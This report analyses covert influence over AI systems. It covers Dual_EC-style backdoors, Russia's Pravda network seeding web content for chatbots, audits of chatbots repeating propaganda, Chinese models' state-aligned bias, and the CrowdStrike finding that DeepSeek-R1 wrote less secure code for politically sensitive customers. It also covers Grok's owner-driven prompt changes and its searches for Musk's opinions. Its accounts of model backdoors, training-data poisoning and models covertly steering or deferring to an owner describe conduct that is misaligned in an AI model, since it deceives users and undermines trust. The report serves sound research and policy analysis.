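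The security company RSA made Dual_EC the default in one of its widely sold products, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), but few systems seem to have used it. Juniper Networks did use it in a line of devices that protect traffic between an organisation's offices, but replaced the suspect constant with one of its own. In December 2015, Juniper announced that an intruder had altered its source code. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) explains that the change replaced Juniper's constant with another. Whoever had chosen the new constant could decrypt traffic passing through the devices.

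The design already had a place for a hidden key, so the intruders could put in their own without stealing the NSA's, if it had one. From 2012 to 2015, customers who had bought Juniper's devices for protection were exposed to someone whom neither Juniper nor the NSA had chosen.

Others could take over a backdoor in an AI system in a similar way. An outsider who learned the condition that triggers it could use it without changing the model, and an intruder with access to the training process might alter the condition or the behaviour it triggers. A government that planted a backdoor in a model its own agencies also used would be relying on no rival ever finding it.

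### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments that buy AI today resemble Crypto AG's customers in some ways. A few companies supply many clients, most of whom can't build an equivalent and have to trust the seller. A supplier can give different customers different versions without most of its staff knowing why.

The Swiss government protected its own communications because its experts could test the machines and influence their design. GPDel concluded that Switzerland should buy encryption only from domestic suppliers, but its own findings show that this isn't enough. Another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. The experts' skill mattered at least as much as the supplier's nationality. Comparable skill is scarcer for AI, because even a model's developers can't reliably tell from its weights what it will do.

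A secret owner of an AI system could do more than Crypto AG's owners could. A weakened cipher machine lets someone else read a message but not change it. The CIA learned what Sadat was telling Cairo, but American negotiators still had to find a way to use it. If Sadat's staff had relied on an AI assistant that the CIA secretly steered, the assistant could have influenced what Egypt asked for. An AI agent with access to payments or military logistics could act on its secret owner's behalf without having to persuade anyone.

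Steering an AI system's advice also leaves more evidence than reading messages does. Crypto AG's customers received their messages intact, so they had little reason for suspicion until an opponent seemed to know too much. Customers who receive slanted advice can save the answers, compare them with another model's, and show them to a journalist. Crypto AG's half-century of secrecy is therefore a poor guide to how long covert steering would stay secret.

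An AI company's secret owner could also read customers' messages, as the CIA did through Crypto AG, and could do so more easily. When a model runs on the supplier's servers, customers send their questions and documents straight to the supplier, so no one needs to intercept or decrypt them. An intelligence service that secretly owned the supplier might decide that reading this material was valuable enough, and not alter the model's answers.

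## Russia's Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

A government that doesn't own an AI company can still publish material online and hope that AI systems pick it up. Researchers suspect this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, the web company in Russian-occupied Crimea that built the sites. That doesn't show who pays for them.

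The network uses software to copy all its articles from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, translate them and post them on many sites at once. The most common sources are the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, according to *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Nobody seems to check the translations. For example, the site aimed at Taiwan spells BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian.

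The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The group counted two days' articles on ten of the network's 97 sites in early 2025, then scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year. Journalists and researchers often repeat the figure as the total for 2024, but output that year was probably lower. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), gives about 6,000 articles a day for 2024, or roughly 2.2 million in total, rising to as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) reports that the network had published more than 6 million articles by November 2025.

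Very few people read the Pravda network's sites. The one aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

### Who the sites are for

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites' most likely audience was software. It called the tactic LLM grooming, publishing large amounts of material online so that chatbots will absorb or cite it. It based this conclusion mainly on how hard the sites are for people to use. They have no search function, the pages often fail to scroll, and pictures overlap the text. The operators don't seem to be trying to attract regular readers, but they do try to rank highly in search engines, which many chatbots rely on.

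The group also considered two other motives. The operators might want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or to make a story more believable by having people see it in several places. The operators could have all three motives at once, and the group wrote only that the network "may have been custom-built" for language models.

Others were less cautious. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, announced eight days later that it had "confirmed" the aim, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). DFRLab called the aim almost certain in 2026. Neither produced an instruction or an internal document from the network.

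The timing of the Pravda network's launch is weak evidence of grooming. The American Sunlight Project dates the launch to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard dates it to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a footnote in the American Sunlight Project's own report also gives early 2022. The operators may have built the sites for search engines and human readers, and found another use for them later.

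The aims of other Russian propagandists are better documented. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions. One plan aimed at Germany set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The people behind the Pravda network probably have similar hopes, but this is an inference from other groups' plans and the state of the websites.

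### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app. Testers asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

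Most users would get better answers than this suggests. A third of the questions came from the pretend propagandist, and some of those included instructions meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution attached. A chatbot that repeats one of these claims may not have got it from the Pravda network, because everything on the network appears somewhere else first. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's false stories.

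Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that journalists had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure details from the network's own stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5% in both cities, while Copilot and Grok were at 3.8% in Bern.

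Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are topics so poorly covered by reliable sources that searches return whatever else exists. They treat this as evidence against grooming, because a deliberate campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill data voids without targeting them. The results are good evidence of where chatbots are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of what the network's operators intended.

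The largest study supports the lower figures. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative. The rate was even lower for questions based on the news, which are probably closer to what most people ask.

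Two other recent studies found higher rates by focusing on harder cases. Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The foundation is separate from the Pravda network, and its claims include a story that Ukraine turns dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

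The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers, though many of those answers included a warning, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of answers, and Mistral in about 34%. The answers also varied by chance. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes and sometimes said there was no evidence.

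| Study | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, some on obscure details | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% on propaganda questions |
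| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a rebuttal | About 70% |

The number of answers in the Demos study comes from Carl Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, a summary by one of its researchers.

### Search results and training data

These rates probably reflect what chatbots find in web searches more than what they learned in training. Developers can block sites from search results, but this may reduce false answers less than they hope. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which removed them from the results almost entirely. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if other sites carry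 the same stories.

Chatbots also cannot always read reliable reporting. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers often charge for access or block AI companies' software, while state media from Russia and elsewhere are free.

Material is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But each monthly release contains about 2 billion items, and developers filter the material before they use it.

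The researchers then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. They couldn't run this test on the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce its material. A model therefore won't necessarily learn what is in the archive, and DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence about Pravda.

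*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data. They knew of no earlier model with similar filtering.

### What the operation has bought

The Pravda network has gained its backers very little compared with Crypto AG. It appears in some chatbot answers on obscure subjects, and more respectable websites link to it. ISD found hundreds of media webpages that did so, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes similar links on Wikipedia. Researchers can detect little effect on answers to the questions people ordinarily ask about Ukraine. When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the network made a difference only if the chatbot wouldn't have found the same story at TASS or RT.

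The network's cost is unknown but probably low by a government's standards, since software does the copying and there are no reporters to pay. In the payoff model, discovery ends a scheme, but the Pravda network grew from five domains to 182 domains and subdomains in the year after Viginum exposed it. Its operators can simply register new web addresses, unlike an intruder in an AI company, who loses access when someone notices. With so little to lose, they could find the network worth running even if each repeated claim were worth almost nothing.

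Its growth is therefore poor evidence that it works. Contractors may also continue for their own reasons. The Social Design Agency's files contain performance targets and view counts, and Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A Western headline about Russia infecting the world's chatbots would help a contractor justify its budget.

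### How far chatbots move opinions

Influence over chatbots could still be very valuable because so many people use them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that more than a billion people use AI and that 42% of American adults search for information with chatbots.

Experiments suggest that chatbots set up to change political opinions can do so. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

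*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It estimated that a model optimised for persuasion could shift opinions by about 16 points on average, measured straight after the conversation. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

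Effects in everyday life are probably smaller, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot and gave it their attention. The experiments also measured a kind of influence that the Pravda network doesn't have, because the researchers had told the chatbots to argue for one side throughout a conversation. Making a chatbot do that requires control of its instructions or training, which an owner or operator has but TigerWeb does not. A planted web page may get a single false claim into an answer, often with a warning beside it, and only when someone asks about the subject.

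## Chinese models used abroad

Unlike TigerWeb, Chinese AI companies control how their models are trained, and the Chinese government has legal power over the companies. Many of their models are open-weight, so developers around the world download them and build products on them. If Beijing wanted to steer those products, it could order the Chinese companies to do so, without having to buy a company in secret or hope that a chatbot picked up a planted article.

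### What Chinese law requires

China's internet regulator set the main rules on content in its Interim Measures of 2023. They require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study of four Chinese models by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes how technical standards test compliance with these rules. Before launching a service, a company must submit 2,000 test questions. For at least 90% of them, its model must either refuse or answer within approved limits. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, though the companies probably write those questions themselves.

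The rules cover services offered to the public in China. But a developer that wants one model for every market has to train it to meet the strictest market's rules, so the effects of the political training remain when the weights are used abroad.

Anyone can read the Measures, so on paper they are open influence. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating its answers to match CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. "Covertly" is an odd description, since the rule is published. However, foreign users can allow for the rule only if they know whose model they are using. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, points out that the loose licences on Chinese open models let a company build a product without disclosing which model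 it uses.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" (quoted in Remler, 2026, *Red Lines*). Remler, of the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request under this law. The 2023 Measures also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. None of this shows that an intelligence service has asked a developer to tamper with a model, but such a request would be secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak reassurance.

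### Who uses the models

Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models that developers created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the first half of 2025. Colville and colleagues also report that Qwen's total downloads passed those of Meta's Llama that September. Downloads measure use only roughly, because one company may download a model and never use it while another serves millions of people from a single copy.

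An investigation by two US House committees provides better evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the results in November, after seven months of questioning Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid the models' developers anything, so figures for spending on Chinese AI would omit both.

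A foreign government has little to gain from influencing most of this work. If a host asks when a guest will arrive, for example, the answer won't involve a political topic such as Taiwan. Coding is more worrying because a flaw in a program can have serious consequences even if the program has nothing to do with politics.

### Tests of political bias

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to iHLS, a defence technology site, the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern was the same in English and Chinese. CAISI was not a neutral tester, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary said the results showed that "American AI dominates".

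Researchers elsewhere have found the same bias by other methods. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and 100 on sensitive American ones to DeepSeek-R1 and other models. R1's answers stood out from the others only on the Chinese topics. Most of the other models were Western, so this difference doesn't show that R1's answers were wrong. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) avoided this problem by using 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving the critical ones.

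CEIAS tested whether the political training affects answers about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher asked models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Questions about food and geography did not prompt this messaging unless they concerned Taiwan. The exact rates are uncertain because the researcher asked each question only once, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through a service that may add its own instructions.

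It isn't clear how much of the bias is in the weights. In the audit of R1, a copy hosted by Amazon did not diverge from the other models. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its answers, which a filter on DeepSeek's website couldn't explain. Training and filters probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on where the user gets the model.

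It is also unclear whether Beijing is trying to persuade foreigners. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and counted the share of CCP talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CEIAS also found much more official messaging in Mandarin than in English, 59% against 24% on the ten most affected topics. Someone trying to persuade foreigners would want the opposite pattern. These results suggest that companies are mainly trying to satisfy a domestic regulator, and that the slant foreigners see is a by-product. Colville and colleagues disagree in part, because some Qwen models gave slanted answers that appeared only in English, and Chinese officials openly discuss using AI to spread favourable stories abroad.

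The US government has published less on this subject lately. CAISI measured only capability and cost when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards against misuse, but included no political questions. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability.

### The insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) links security flaws in code written by DeepSeek-R1 to politically sensitive details in the prompt. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the instructions by adding irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It tried 121 versions of the wording for each task and repeated every request five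 times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

When prompts had no added details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. R1 also refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

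The law's requirements could explain the refusals but not the insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the code, but there are three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is chance. Each version of the wording produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 flawed programs, where the usual rate would give about 48. With 121 versions, the largest gap could plausibly be that big by luck. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) shows how easily such gaps arise. It told GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, about different kinds of user and ran an automated security check on the programs it wrote. The number of flagged problems ranged from 34 to 71 per type of user, against 48 when the prompt described nobody, and the researchers saw no systematic pattern. CrowdStrike's case is stronger than the Tibet figure alone suggests, because it also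 found significant effects for several other subjects the CCP is hostile to, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers behaved in much the same way. But it didn't publish the result for each version of the wording.

Another possible explanation is a side effect of political training. CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association made its programming more careless. Other researchers have shown that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The CEIAS results make such an effect more believable, since rules about China evidently changed what models wrote about Australia, but the results don't show that these rules also affect code.

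The third is deliberate design. China's security services would presumably like access to the computers of Tibetan and Uyghur organisations, but the flaws CrowdStrike describes would be a poor way to get it. One program wasn't valid code. A website for a Uyghur group had no working login, so anyone could open its administration page, and a competent tester would notice that at once. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

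Another laboratory could test whether the result was due to chance by repeating the experiment with the wording and scoring method chosen in advance. The new experiment should include groups that are unpopular everywhere, such as the Islamic State, which is on CrowdStrike's list. If that name worsened the code as much as "Uyghurs" did, in Western models as well as R1, Chinese politics would be a poor explanation.

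It is harder to tell whether the less safe code is a side effect of political training or deliberate sabotage. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with the Chinese government, and measured its effect on answers to 30 sensitive questions. If suppressing this pattern also made the code for Tibetan customers safer, political training would be the likely cause. Sabotage would more probably produce subtle flaws of a consistent type that someone could exploit later. Proof of intent would have to come from the training data, internal documents or a witness.

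### How much this should worry foreign users

Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least concerning form of subversion because it is easy to find. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own servers, question it for as long as they like without the developer seeing what they ask, and retrain it if they dislike the answers. Crypto AG's customers could do little of this. According to IANS, even the House committees accept that a company hosting a Chinese model on American servers is much less likely to expose its users' data to China.

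Chinese companies also have a lot to lose. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. A proven backdoor would presumably destroy much of that value and hurt other Chinese developers too. It would also damage the government's plans, since the State Council wants China's open-source AI to have "international influence".

Retraining works less well than its advocates assume. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released versions of its model with the refusals removed. Colville and colleagues report that these versions answered questions the original had refused, but still presented the Chinese government's view. They tested models from ten companies, including products that others had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of that view.

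Finding the visible bias also reveals nothing about hidden behaviour, and may even make testers complacent. Airbnb has good reason to check that its assistant handles refunds correctly, but no reason to ask it for software for a Tibetan power station. Looking inside the model is of limited help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that ranks subjects by how suspicious a model's internal activity looks. For a model that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, the method scored up to 0.94, where random guessing would score 0.17. For political censorship, where guessing would score 0.16, it scored at most 0.54 on Qwen2.5 and 0.22 on DeepSeek, even though anyone can find DeepSeek's bias by asking about Tiananmen.

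The threat of losing customers is also weaker than it looks. In the payoff model, the principal who gains from steering also bears the penalty, but the Chinese state would gain while most of the loss would fall on a company that couldn't refuse its demands. Customers like Airbnb and DoorDash pay the developers nothing, so losing them would cost little for now. That may change, because the House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

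Open weights would also limit what an intelligence service could do. Once a customer has downloaded a model, the developer can't alter that copy, so any backdoor would have to be built in before anyone knew who would use the model or for what. The developer also couldn't remove the evidence later. But the copy may stay in use for a long time, which helps a state prepared to wait for a crisis. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months.

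When an organisation chooses a model, the job matters more than the developer's nationality. The bias makes these models a bad choice for foreign policy analysis, where CEIAS's results show the damage directly, but it hardly affects a restaurant's delivery estimates. Code for sensitive systems deserves the most caution, even though there is much less evidence of a problem there.

### What governments have restricted

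Governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's app and their own use of it. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, chiefly over data security. These measures don't stop a private company from downloading DeepSeek's model weights.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States had imposed no general ban on these models by mid-October 2026 and was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and competition from American models. In June, a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and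 100-plus Chinese firms*. Listing DeepSeek might not have reduced the use of its models. Zhipu is already on the list, and CAISI, a US government body, still downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The two sides roughly agree on cost, since the committees concede that no American open-weight model yet matches the price and performance that drew companies to the Chinese ones.

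## Grok: an owner's views in a model that governments buy

An AI company's owner can have its model changed without an intelligence law. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and made the company part of SpaceX, his space company, in February 2026. Grok also answers questions on X, the social network he owns. During 2025, as the US government was starting to buy Grok, users repeatedly found it giving answers that protected Musk or echoed his opinions. xAI blamed two incidents on unapproved changes and called another unintended, but it also deliberately shifted Grok's answers to the political right.

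### Two unapproved changes

xAI let users read Grok 3's system prompt. In February 2025, days after the model's release, X users found an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change by February 23.

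On May 14, Grok began telling people on X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted similar claims. The replies went on for several hours before xAI stopped and deleted them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The following night, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised extra checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't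 say what had happened to the staff responsible.

Both accounts come only from xAI, which had an obvious interest in clearing its owner. Even if they are complete, they are not reassuring, because one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X, and somebody bypassed the review process that existed by May.

### Changes made on purpose

Musk has been open about wanting different answers from Grok. When a user asked it what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

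In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*) and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims, then brought it back about a week later. xAI gave that instruction deliberately but presumably didn't want Grok to behave this way.

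To measure the effect of these changes, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation, using system prompts that xAI had written at different times. By July 11 the answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). Because the reporters varied the instructions, their test is better evidence of a cause than most tests of political bias, which find only that a model leans one way. Judging by the mixed results, a few lines about distrusting the media don't let an owner choose every answer.

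xAI sold businesses a version without the added instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A government agency might therefore buy Grok without buying the slant, depending on which instructions come with it.

Much of this influence was open. Musk complained and promised fixes in public, and xAI published prompts. A regular user of X could take his views into account, but someone who uses Grok through an agency's software may not know whose model it is.

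### The searches for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. Willison, an independent AI researcher, asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The chatbot displayed its searches as it worked, and one was for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel".

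In another user's attempt, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok produced a table of arguments from both sides despite the one-word limit.

Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

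The behaviour was probably an accident. Someone who wanted Grok to follow Musk is unlikely to have made the behaviour depend on whether a question used "you" or "one", or to have left the searches visible. But this isn't proven, because the prompt and the searches don't show which answers xAI rewarded in training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, "systematically" consulted one person's views, which is too strong because the behaviour varied between attempts. If xAI's account is right, it also wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it.

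It does show that a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone arranging it. xAI's remedy was also only an instruction, which probably left the tendency in the weights. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reported that later in 2025 Grok was rating Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. It is unclear whether that had the same cause.

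### What a political lean says about the owner

A chatbot's political answers alone reveal little about whether its owner shaped them. In an October 2026 study, Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked chatbots to choose between candidates in nearly 500 US elections. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of races, while OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). GPT had the stronger lean, even though OpenAI has no owner who promises to fix GPT's politics overnight.

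Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok carried extra instructions that users couldn't see. Babuschkin said in February 2025 that the system was working because users could read the prompts and report a bad one. Hidden instructions aren't necessarily harmful, but these weaken his argument because users can't report instructions they can't see.

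Musk's efforts haven't always moved Grok as far as he would like, either. In May 2025, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions. Respondents rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies, as an opinion article in The New Republic points out.

### The work Grok took on

Officials had doubts about Grok before any of these incidents. The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with Claude and others, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because it was hard to trace the data xAI had trained it on.

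In July 2025, the Pentagon gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported the agreements a week after Grok's Hitler posts. FedScoop reported that two people had told Wired they believed the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped an earlier deal with xAI because of those posts. But in September the GSA signed a deal offering Grok to agencies for $0.42 each. GSA (2025) said the deal had its lowest price and longest term to date.

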